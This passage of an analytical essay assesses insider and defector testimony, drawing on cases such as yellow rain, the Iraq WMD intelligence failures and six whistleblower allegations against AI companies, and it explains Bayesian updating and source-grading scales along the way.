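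A Lao pilot who defected seemed to provide independent support from the attackers' side. He had fired rockets and seen their coloured smoke himself, but he only "surmised" that it was poison. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that a US Air Force pilot questioned him again and concluded that the rockets were very unlikely to have carried chemicals.

The yellow spots that refugees handed in were mostly pollen. The grains came from local plants and were hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it, and no two spots had the same mixture. In March 1984 researchers in Thailand watched a swarm of wild honeybees, flying almost too high to see, cover about an acre with identical yellow droppings. Some Hmong who were shown bee droppings identified them as the poison.

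The chemical evidence also weakened. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in several samples, with the highest level in a yellow powder from Laos. The US Army's laboratory and Britain's at Porton Down tested portions of the same powder and found none. Defenders of the accusation replied that the poison had broken down in storage, and Tucker cites an experiment in which it disappeared from leaves in less than a week. But the powder was about seven months old when Minnesota received it, so rapid decay is hard to reconcile with the high reading.

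Allied support was equally weak. An ally's endorsement is independent only if it rests on the ally's own evidence. Britain said in June 1982 that it believed chemical weapons had been used, probably including these poisons. Porton Down then tested about 70 samples and found none of the poisons, but the government did not disclose this until 1986. In the meantime, some Americans claimed that Britain was withholding proof to avoid offending Moscow.

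Meselson had helped develop the bee explanation and was defending his own work, but many of the damaging facts came from government laboratories and telegrams. Katz and Singer's *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007), the main dissent, drew on 8,529 pages of declassified documents and concluded that chemical or toxin attacks had probably occurred. Katz and Singer trust the early interviews more than the later ones, because by 1983 refugees knew they could benefit from being victims. That motive would explain new false claims better than it explains why people withdrew old ones. Katz and Singer also found that between 1979 and 1982 the refugees' reports matched other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths, more than 60 per cent of the time. But the Hmong were under air attack, so their reports should match the flights whether the aircraft carried poison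 or ordinary bombs.

Katz and Singer's better points are that bees cannot explain the reports from Afghanistan or the poison reported in victims' blood. They state that every control blood sample, from people who had not reported an attack, was negative, but Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military report that listed 24 of 146 controls as positive. Katz and Singer give 146 as the number of alleged victims tested, so one side may have confused the two groups. Nobody can repeat the tests, because the samples have been destroyed.

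Hillmer and Yang (2017), in *Ignorance as Bias*, object to how journalists have dismissed Hmong witnesses and want further study. The Hmong certainly suffered bombardment, disease and many deaths. But a villager could be right that her family fell ill after an aircraft passed and still be wrong about what the spots on the leaves were. On the present evidence, the claim of toxin warfare is unproven and probably false.

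### When the program may simply be well hidden

When a search fails to support a claim, the claim's defenders can reply that a skilled concealer leaves no trace. They are sometimes right. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat behind its civilian cover from the mid-1970s, and an investigator who insisted on physical proof in 1985 would have missed it.

Investigators should expect to find nothing if a program is perfectly hidden, but also if there is no program. Good concealment can therefore explain a failed search, but the failure is never evidence for the defector's claim. Relying on this explanation also makes the claim less plausible, because a program that produces no waste, makes no purchases and has no talkative staff is much less likely than one that is merely secret.

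Before the 2003 war, American intelligence analysts largely discounted denials that Iraq had secret weapons but used exiles' claims that it did. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* reports that Iraq's foreign minister, whom the CIA had recruited, and Iraqi scientists whom it had secretly approached all denied that the weapons existed. The minister might not have known about a secret arsenal, which was a fair reason to treat his denial with caution but not to trust the exiles instead.

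Concealment also takes work that others may notice. Iraq's magnets became visible in 1991 because Iraqis kept moving them. Someone who claims that a government emptied a plant should therefore say roughly how many trucks it needed, when they left and where they went, so that investigators can look for traces of the move. Finding none where they would expect some counts against the claim.

American officials explained the pollen in yellow rain by saying that the Soviets had added it so that the dried poison would blow about as dust and lodge in people's lungs. This explanation could be tested, and it failed because the spots did not turn to dust easily and the pollen was from Southeast Asia. When someone asked John Hawes, a State Department official, why every sample contained pollen, he gave an answer that would have fitted any sample. He said he had no idea how the Soviets made the substance: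 "We've not been in their factory."

The failure to find weapons was more significant. More than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets, yet nobody ever recovered an authenticated chemical munition. A rocket casing is harder to carry through the jungle than a leaf, but soldiers fighting near the Thai border would not have had to carry one far.

Before a search, investigators should agree on which excuses they would accept if it fails. If they accept that the equipment has been moved, they should search the new location and count a second failure more heavily against the claim. After several failures, each with a new excuse that nothing else supports, they should stop acting on the claim, though they can reopen it if someone brings a document or a sample.

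## Turning the evidence into a judgement, and withdrawing it when it fails

After questioning a defector and looking for corroboration, investigators have to decide how far to believe the claim. Most do this by instinct and describe the result with a word such as "credible" or "likely". They can use arithmetic to work out how much each piece of evidence should change their minds and to check whether they have counted something twice, but it can't replace missing evidence.

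### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds. A claim with a 20 per cent chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, because it is four times as likely to be false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

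Suppose analysts think the odds are 1 to 4 that a country has a secret germ plant. A defector then says he worked in one, and they judge that he would be four times as likely to say so if the plant existed. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50 per cent chance. If two more defectors tell the same story, the result depends on where they got it:

| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
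| No testimony | 1/4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One defector | 1/4 × 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three independent defectors | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One defector and two who repeat his story | 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The two who repeat the story have a ratio of 1 because, once they had heard it, they would tell it whether or not the plant existed. Busy readers can easily miss this. The Silberman–Robb commission observed in *Case Study* that a daily stream of reports to the president seemed to confirm a claim even when every report came from the same source.

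Analysts are rarely certain that sources are independent, and even a small doubt can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose each defector would tell the story 80 per cent of the time if the plant existed and 20 per cent of the time if it did not, which gives the ratio of 4. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that an exile group coached all three to tell it regardless of the truth, the combined ratio falls from 64 to about 9, and the probability from 94 to 70 per cent. A fourth defector who told the same story, and whom the same group might have coached, would lower the probability slightly, to 68 per cent, because each further matching account makes coaching more likely. Investigators would learn more by finding out whether the first three had ever met.

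### How reward-seekers weaken a report

The likelihood ratio also depends on how many people would tell the same story falsely. Imagine 1,000 refugees from the country. If the plant exists, 30 of them know about it and report it. Another 10 invent such a story, hoping for a residence permit, whether or not it exists. A refugee picked at random is then four times as likely to report a plant if it exists (40 in 1,000) as if it does not (10 in 1,000).

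If word spreads that people can get permits by telling weapons stories, the number of inventors might rise to 90. There would then be 120 reports if the program exists and 90 if it doesn't, so the ratio falls to 1.33, and a single report raises the probability only from 20 to 25 per cent, even though the honest witnesses' accounts haven't changed. Questioners can raise the ratio again by asking about things that only an insider would know. If their questions expose 80 of the 90 inventors and none of the honest refugees, the ratio returns to 4.

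In the laboratory game about whistleblowers, protecting anyone who filed a report cut this ratio for low-productivity employees from about 3.3 to 1.2. If the odds were 1 to 4 before a report, one report would raise the probability to 23 per cent with protection, compared with 45 per cent without it.

### The limits of invented numbers

Nobody has measured such ratios for defectors, so a figure of 4 is only an opinion, and an analyst who wants to reach 94 per cent can choose figures that get there. It is more honest to give ranges. If the prior odds lie anywhere between 1 to 10 and 1 to 2, and the ratio anywhere between 2 and 8, the probability after one defector's testimony is between 17 and 80 per cent. This range is too wide for one untested source to settle much.

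Analysts should write down their prior odds before they read the testimony. This matters most when the story fits what they already believe, as Curveball's did. A story that fits a country's past behaviour is more likely to be true, but the prior odds already include that. Analysts who also treat the fit as a sign of the source's honesty count the past behaviour twice.

High prior odds can also limit how much honest testimony changes a judgement. An analyst who was 80 per cent sure that Iraq had biological weapons, and who gave Kamel's denial a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of their destruction, should still have put the chance that they existed at 50 per cent. The commission accepted that doubts would have remained even if the CIA had recruited one of Saddam's confidants. But a 50 per cent chance is far below the "high confidence" that the agencies expressed in 2002.

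### How much certainty an action needs

Whether a 50 per cent chance is enough depends on what someone proposes to do about it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *C* the cost of acting if it is false, and *L* the extra harm from failing to act if it is true. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when:

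*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a wasted inspection does 1 unit of harm and missing a real plant does 99. An inspection is then justified if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the plant exists. If a mistaken war does 900 units of harm and failing to fight does 100, the threshold for war is 90 per cent. By these figures, a single defector's word easily justifies sending inspectors but falls far short of justifying a war. Three defectors would pass the threshold for war if they were independent, but not if the same person might have coached them.

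The units are made up, and people will disagree about them. A supporter of the Iraq war could argue that a germ attack on a city would be as bad as a mistaken invasion, which would lower the threshold to 50 per cent. But a war kills people even when the weapons are real, so *L* is the harm the war would prevent minus the harm it would do. If the war would do more harm than it prevented, no degree of certainty could justify it. *L* also depends on the alternative to war. Inspectors were already at work in Iraq in early 2003, and the more they could do to contain a real program, the less would be lost by waiting.

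An inspection also changes the probability that a suspected plant exists. If searchers would find a real plant nine times in ten and they find nothing, a 50 per cent probability falls to about 9 per cent. Governments that can wait should therefore usually inspect first.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, drew a similar lesson at a meeting in 2006. Its minutes, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016), record that the more important a subject became, the more rigorous the checks needed to be. Robin Butler's review found that in 2002 British intelligence had instead given untried agents more credence than usual, because it had few sources and ministers wanted answers quickly.

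### Grading sources from A to F

Intelligence officers seldom write down odds. Many use the NATO system, also known as the Admiralty Code, which has been common in defence work since the 1940s. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number, so a report might carry the grade B2. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the US Army's wording:

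| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade reflects how often the source's past reports proved true, so it helps little with most defectors. A new source has no record and should get an F, which means the source's reliability is unknown, not poor. A good record can also mislead. Butler found that SIS had asked agents with proven records to report on matters well outside their usual subjects, and that their reports became more speculative as a result.

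Another problem is that the top mark for information does not require the confirming sources to be independent. Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm each other by reporting the same highly improbable claim.

### How consistently people use the grades

In an American field exercise that James Baker and colleagues described in 1968, officers hardly used most of the scale. Matching grades such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87 per cent of the total, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent, so readers could not use the grades to tell most reports apart. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answer 15 per cent of the time on the letter and 49 per cent on the number. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not help.

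Samet tested how readers understand the grades. He asked 37 US Army captains, who had nearly finished an intelligence course, to choose the more believable of two graded reports 100 times and to assign probabilities to the grades. They repeated the tasks two weeks later. Each captain gave fairly consistent probabilities, but different captains gave very different probabilities for the same grade. So an officer who sends a report graded B2 can't know how the reader will interpret the grade. The results may make the scale look better than it is, because Samet excluded another 12 officers whose answers were incoherent.

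About three-quarters of the captains treated the letter and the number as closely linked, although the Army's manual told them to judge the two separately. This was reasonable, because a reliable source's report is more likely to be true. But if the officer who assigned the number already considered the source's record, a reader who combines the number with the letter counts that record twice.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave similar tasks to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. The analysts thought an E1 report (confirmed information from an unreliable source) was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report (improbable information from a completely reliable source). But they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information, not the source. Changing a single word in the question can therefore change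 which report seems better.

An earlier experiment by David Mandel and colleagues suggested that people judge less consistently when the letter and number disagree. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency differently and found that their analysts were least consistent when the letter and number matched. Kelly's team suspects that the earlier result came from how it was scored, so it is still unclear whether mixed grades confuse readers.

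### Proposed replacements

Samet proposed replacing both marks with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. Readers would at least agree on what 60 per cent means. But the number would also include the grader's prior odds, and a reader with the same suspicions might count them twice. If the source later proved to be a liar, nobody could tell how much of the 60 per cent had rested on him. A likelihood ratio with a sentence of explanation would avoid both problems, though officers would need practice to use it.

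In another technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and mark which evidence is inconsistent with each. This can stop them from considering only their favourite. American and British handbooks recommend it, but Dhami et al. (2019) note that researchers have tested it very little, and that its results differ from those of Bayes' rule when one explanation starts out much more likely than the others. That is common with defector testimony, since the existence of a secret weapons program may seem very unlikely at first or, as with Iraq in 2002, already be widely believed.

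### "Credible" and "multiple sources"

The American estimate of October 2002 described Curveball as a defector the intelligence agencies deemed "credible". According to the commission, the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. An ordinary reader would have thought they had checked the man and found him reliable. The estimate did not mention that the agencies had never had direct access to him, or that the Germans found him hard to handle.

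The agencies also attributed their judgement about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". This was literally true, but nearly all the reports came from Curveball. As the claim became more important, the wording had become vaguer, from "a single source" in December 2000 to "defectors" in July 2002.

The agencies could have written accurately, in one sentence, that nearly all their information about the mobile plants came from one Iraqi refugee, whom no American intelligence officer had questioned and whose job nobody had confirmed. Ministers and senators might still have believed him, but they would have known the risk of relying on him.

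Words such as "credible" also suggest what the reader should do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the opposite. They tested forecasts, not descriptions of sources, but a minister who hears that a defector is credible may well take it as permission to quote him. Using numbers did not always help forecasters, however. Among those who gave an event a low probability, it helped the reputation of those who turned out wrong but hurt that of those who turned out right.

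### A fabrication notice without a recall

A fabrication notice warns intelligence users that an agency judges a source to be a fabricator. A recall withdraws the reports the agency has already issued from that source. An agency that sends only the notice leaves the false reports in the files, where analysts can find them again.

The DIA issued a fabrication notice in May 2002 about the Iraqi major whom the INC had presented, but it did not recall his report on mobile laboratories. Analysts were using the report again by July, and it went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. Because the DIA had not linked the notice to the original report, analysts had to remember the notice and also recognise the report as his, which was not always obvious from the text. A DIA division chief who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but he said nothing because he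 did not realise that the claim under discussion came from the major.

The DIA also let the civil engineer's report stand after he contradicted himself in October 2003, and had still not recalled or corrected it when the commission finished its work in March 2005.

The CIA was slow to recall three reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers describing the supposed deal, and State Department analysts soon doubted that they were genuine. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the IAEA received copies early the next year, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One paper dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its own reports rested on the forgeries, and it withdrew those reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

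When one country withdraws an intelligence report, another may still stand by the claim. In December 2004 the JIC still stood by separate British intelligence about Iraqi interest in uranium from Niger. It noted that the Iraq Survey Group disputed this, but said it could not share the intelligence with the group. If the British intelligence did not depend on the forged Niger documents, the forgeries did not discredit it, but outsiders could not check whether it was independent.

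Analysts who receive a recall have to redo the calculation for every judgement that used the report. If one of three independent defectors proves to be a liar, the 94 per cent in the earlier example falls to 80. If the other two were only repeating him, the probability returns to 20. It does not normally fall below 20, because the plant may exist even though he lied about it.

### Britain's late withdrawals

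Britain withdrew three sets of reports about Iraqi weapons, all of them after the invasion:

| Reports | Warning | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| SIS's new source on chemical and biological production, September 2002 | SIS had doubts by December 2002 and learned in mid-February 2003 that he had been lying to it. | 29 July 2003 |
| The claim that Iraq could fire chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes | SIS told the government of its doubts on 2 June 2004, after meeting the man supposedly behind the claim. | 28 September 2004 |
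| Curveball on mobile plants | The CIA recalled its reports in May 2004. | 29 September 2004 |

In the first and worst case, SIS did not tell the prime minister's office what it had learned in February 2003. On 3 April, two weeks into the war, it combined the source's two reports into one and sent it to a wider group of officials. The combined report mentioned some doubts but did not disown the material. In June SIS officers finally met the Iraqi who the source claimed had given him the information. The Iraqi denied providing any of it.

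Even then, SIS worried that a withdrawal would damage its reputation. In early July one of its officers wrote that the withdrawal should not cause "wide-spread scepticism" about the service's other reports on chemical weapons. The concern was understandable, but a false source who passed the checks is a good reason to re-examine the others. The day after the withdrawal, Dearlove, the head of SIS, wrote to Blair that he was confident the prewar intelligence would prove correct, and did not mention any doubts.

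SIS did not send the withdrawal notice to Blair's office. A senior officer later told the Iraq Inquiry that such notices are "not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read". Blair had heard the alarming claim in person from the head of the service, but he told Parliament that he learned of its withdrawal only as a result of Butler's review, which appeared almost a year after the withdrawal (Hansard, 2004). A service could avoid this by sending each withdrawal to everyone who received the original report and, if its head delivered the report in person, having the head deliver the correction in person too.

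SIS was also slow to give up on Curveball. In June 2004, a month after the CIA's recall, it still thought it was too early to discard everything he had said. By September it was no longer sure that he had ever told the Germans that the trucks were for biological weapons. The government announced the last two withdrawals that October, 18 months too late to affect the decision to invade. A minister told the House of Lords that this was "normal practice in such cases" (Hansard).

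In December 2004 the JIC compared its 2002 judgements with the Iraq Survey Group's findings and concluded that it could not currently substantiate those on Iraq's production and possession of chemical and biological agents. Butler had already noted that SIS still trusted two of its main sources after the war, and that their reports had been less worrying than the rest. Readers in 2002 had naturally paid more attention to the alarming reports.

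### Sourcing rules since the war

By March 2005 the DIA had begun to reissue reports from fabricators with the fabrication or recall notice electronically attached. The CIA's director was working on procedures to link reports and corrections across all the agencies. The commission warned that nobody could yet trace which finished papers and briefings had relied on a particular source. As a result, an agency could recall a report without knowing which officials the report had misled.

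The main American sourcing rules are now in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which replaced a 2007 version. It is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Analysts must give a numbered reference for each source that a judgement depends on. They must also cite the most original source they can use, which should make circular reporting easier to spot, and describe what affects each source's quality. This may include access, motive, possible bias, the age of the information and whether anyone has validated the source.

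The directive also "strongly" encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which of them matter most to the main judgements, and which meaningfully support or contradict each other. Such a summary would have shown how much the 2002 estimate depended on Curveball, so it is a pity that the directive does not require one. In a crisis, analysts may also issue a paper first and add the references up to 30 days later, by which time a government could already have started a war.

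Agencies must remove the source references from versions meant for the public. This protects informants, but voters and most journalists then see the conclusions without the descriptions that would help them judge the evidence. The directive covers how to cite sources but not what an agency must do when one proves false.

Other rules fill some of the gaps. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires all analytic papers to follow the sourcing directive. An ODNI technical standard records citations in a form that computers can search, partly so that agencies can see how often analysts use each collector's reports. This should help with the tracing problem that the commission described. ODNI also has a standard for public and commercial information, which GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes as the first of several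 planned updates. According to Pangea Research, it covers information that a commercial supplier has repackaged and how analysts should document their use of AI tools. Repackaging and AI tools can both hide the fact that several accounts came from one person.

These rules depend on managers who enforce them and on analysts who feel free to report that a favoured source is weak. *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (Myre, 2026) reports that critics say President Trump is dismantling much of what the agencies built after the attacks of 11 September 2001. ODNI dates from that period, and it is unclear how firmly anyone will enforce its sourcing rules if it loses staff or authority.

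## What insiders have alleged about AI companies, and how the claims held up

Employees of AI companies have accused their employers of copying a rival's model, rushing safety tests and keeping research secret. Nobody has searched these companies' files as the Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq's, but contracts leak, outsiders can examine published models, and courts can make people testify. Six allegations made between 2023 and 2025 can now be compared with later evidence, which supports some much more strongly than others.

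### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He said that refusing had cost him shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders, cites press estimates that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

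He knew the agreement first-hand because he had been asked to sign it and had declined. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and his readiness to lose money for that freedom is good evidence that he meant it. He also thought the company was neglecting safety, which gave him a reason to describe it harshly, so the text of the agreement was better evidence than his word.

On 17 May the news site Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. Departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed, or they could lose shares they had already earned. Anyone who had signed was forbidden to support Kokotajlo, so the silence of earlier leavers was no evidence against him.

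The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then told former staff that it had never done so, and promised to release most of them from the agreements and drop the clause. These statements confirmed the main claim, since a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. Altman also said he had not known about the provision for taking shares back. Vox reported evidence that he and other leaders had approved it, but executives sometimes sign papers they have not read, so his knowledge of the provision is less certain than the terms of the agreement.

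The number of people affected is also uncertain. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 may have signed the agreements, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. In July 2024 insiders complained to the SEC that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law, but no resulting action is publicly known.

### Huawei's Pangu model

In mid-2025 Huawei released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its language model Pangu Pro MoE, so anyone could compare them with another model's. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei called Pangu Pro MoE the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips. Evidence that it was copied from another model would therefore have been embarrassing.

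On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) compared Pangu with Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Language models process text in layers, each containing four tables of weights that control which earlier words the model attends to. For each table, the researchers measured how widely the weights were spread in every layer, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. They then scored how closely the two models' curves matched, where 1 is a perfect match. The four scores were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

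The next day Huawei denied training Pangu on top of another company's model. It said that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had properly labelled the borrowed parts. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the analysis had found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei's explanation could account for that notice, and reusing code is not evidence of reusing a model's weights.

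Within days, an anonymous author who claimed to work at Huawei published a much more detailed accusation. According to AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), the author alleged that a Huawei team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly presented other companies' trained models as its own, first Qwen 2.5 and later DeepSeek-V3. Meanwhile, the author said, another team with worse access to computers had struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's chips. The author admired this second team and resented how the company had treated it, which is a believable motive for telling the truth but also for exaggerating the Small Model Lab's guilt.

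The author's agreement with HonestAGI about Qwen adds little, because anyone could have read HonestAGI's analysis and repeated it. The claims about DeepSeek and a cover-up were new, but the cover-up claim was hearsay. The author had "heard from colleagues" that the lab tried to remove traces of Qwen, partly by training on dirty data.

HonestAGI's test was suggestive but not decisive. It reduced each large table to one number per layer, and Yoon and colleagues themselves found scores of up to 0.9 between different Qwen models, which they attributed partly to shared training methods. Pangu's score was only slightly higher. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The deletion doesn't make the calculation wrong, and anyone with both models' weights could repeat it.

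Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, applied a stricter test and concluded that Pangu had reused Qwen's weights. A language model stores a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If two companies train models independently, the order of the numbers is arbitrary, so the tenth number in one model's lists doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other's. Zhang searched for the pairing of positions that best lined up the two models, then calculated how likely such a close match would be by chance.

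Two of Zhang's experiments answer obvious objections:

- **Similar training data.** Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of text and two random starting points. Models with the same starting point matched. Models with different starting points did not, even if they had learned from the same text.
- **A different vocabulary.** Pangu divides text into fragments differently from Qwen. Zhang gave a small Qwen model a new, blank vocabulary and continued its training. The test found no significant match after 1.6 billion fragments but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion. Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion.

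The method can't show which of two models came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before Huawei released Pangu. A later, more cautious version of Zhang's paper lists Pangu among models "of unclear origin" and states that the method is not meant for making accusations. *modelDNA* (2026) uses HonestAGI's measure as its main signal for tracing a model's ancestry, but this does not confirm the measure's best-known result.

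Huawei probably reused Qwen's weights. No comparable evidence supports the insider's claims about DeepSeek or deliberate disguise. Investigators could check the claim about Qwen only because Huawei had published its model's weights. Otherwise, they would have had only an anonymous account and a denial.

### Meta's Llama 4 scores

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with impressive results on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Users soon noticed that the version Meta entered in a popular public ranking was not the one they could download. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a list of 16 cases from 2025 and 2026, includes reports from unnamed Meta engineers that the company had submitted a specially optimised version. An anonymous post had also alleged that Meta trained its models on the test questions.

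Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the work at Meta, denied training on test questions. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, he said other people failed to reproduce the scores because of differences between cloud services. Those differences could explain why the same model performed unevenly, but not why Meta had entered a different model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, supported part of the allegation as he left to found his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying "Results were fudged a little bit" and reports his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun worked in Meta's research lab rather than the group that built Llama, so he may have learned this from colleagues. He had long argued that the industry relied too heavily on language models,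 and he was about to compete with Meta. But his statement fits what outsiders had already found. The claim that Meta used different versions is well supported, while the more serious claim about test questions is still unproven.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. According to AIWI, the sources were eight people familiar with the testing, including one who had tested a model called o3. They said testers had previously been given six months for one model and had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. They also said OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released.

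OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, so it was disputing that they had become worse but not that they had become shorter. According to AIWI, the story was also corroborated by METR, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies. An outside tester knows how much time it had but not everything that OpenAI's own staff did. Readers also cannot tell whether the eight people spoke from separate experience or had discussed the matter among themselves, because the newspaper withheld their names.

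The claim about time is probably true. To find out whether the shorter tests missed anything important, someone would have to retest the released versions for longer and compare the results.

### Q* and the memo about Altman

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and an unnamed person told The Verge that the board never received one. Altman, who soon got his job back, declined to discuss the matter, but he called it an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project was real.

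Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become a project called Strawberry. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. The leakers had correctly described an important line of research about ten months before the public could use it. But the release did not establish whether the letter existed, or whether fear of the discovery contributed to Altman's dismissal.

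Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had given the board another reason to dismiss Altman. He wrote a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. According to AIWI, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that executives had documented dozens of alleged lies with screenshots. In one case, Altman reportedly told the board that the legal department had approved a model's release, and a company lawyer denied it. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's review.

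In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He admitted that things he had thought he knew were second-hand. His testimony did not settle whether every accusation was true, and the screenshots may be accurate, but a director who heard similar complaints from Sutskever and Murati could easily have counted one witness as two.

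### How often the evidence was decisive

| Allegation | Best evidence | Well supported | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | The agreements and OpenAI's reply | The terms and the threat to take back shares | What Altman knew |
| Huawei's Pangu | Comparison of weights | Reuse of Qwen, probably | DeepSeek and the cover-up |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Differences that users noticed, and LeCun's statement | Use of a special version | Training on test questions |
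| OpenAI's safety tests | Eight sources, METR and OpenAI's reply | Shorter testing | Whether the tests missed dangers |
| Q* | A later product | The research project | The letter and its effect |
| The memo about Altman | Sworn testimony | The origin of much of the evidence | The truth of each accusation |

Later evidence supported at least part of what insiders alleged in all six cases, but it left at least one important question unanswered in each. It was most useful when the allegation concerned something outsiders could examine, such as a contract or a published model. Claims about what executives knew or intended were much harder to check.

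Among the 16 anonymous cases on AIWI's list, confirmation is less common. In one, Meta admitted that a leaked policy was genuine. The 200-page document had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and the company revised it. In another, Elon Musk's company xAI told lawmakers that outdated instructions had contributed to offensive answers from its chatbot, Grok. For most of the others, AIWI records consequences such as inquiries, bad publicity or departures. These indicate that people took a claim seriously, but they don't confirm it, just as the invasion of Iraq didn't confirm Curveball's story.

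Two allegations from 2026 are too recent to judge. A court may be able to test the claim reported in iTech Post's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety* (2026) by comparing the date of the engineer's complaint with the company's records of the dismissal. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company's culture in an essay and called for standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to KLVI AM 560's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). His criticism is too general for any single document to confirm or refute, though specific incidents could support it.

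These six allegations are famous, like the 30 whistleblower cases discussed earlier, so they can't show how often AI insiders tell the truth. AIWI chose its 16 anonymous and six named cases from more than 70, relied on public information and did not ask the companies to corroborate it. Thirteen of the 16 anonymous cases concern OpenAI or xAI, which may reflect reporters' interest as well as the companies' conduct. AIWI exists to help insiders speak up, so it has a reason to prefer cases where doing so achieved something.

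None of the six allegations involved breaking a treaty. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allowed reuse with proper credit, so the allegation against Huawei was mainly that it had lied about the model's origin. OpenAI could legally shorten its tests. A developer breaking an international ban would have much more reason to destroy records and withhold its models, and its employees would probably risk more by talking.

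## Judging a claim of covert automated AI research

No international agreement restricts AI research yet, so nobody has had to judge an insider's claim that a developer is secretly breaking one. Several groups have drafted agreements or studied how governments could enforce them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals and lists whistleblower protection in five of them.

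### What the proposals ask of insiders

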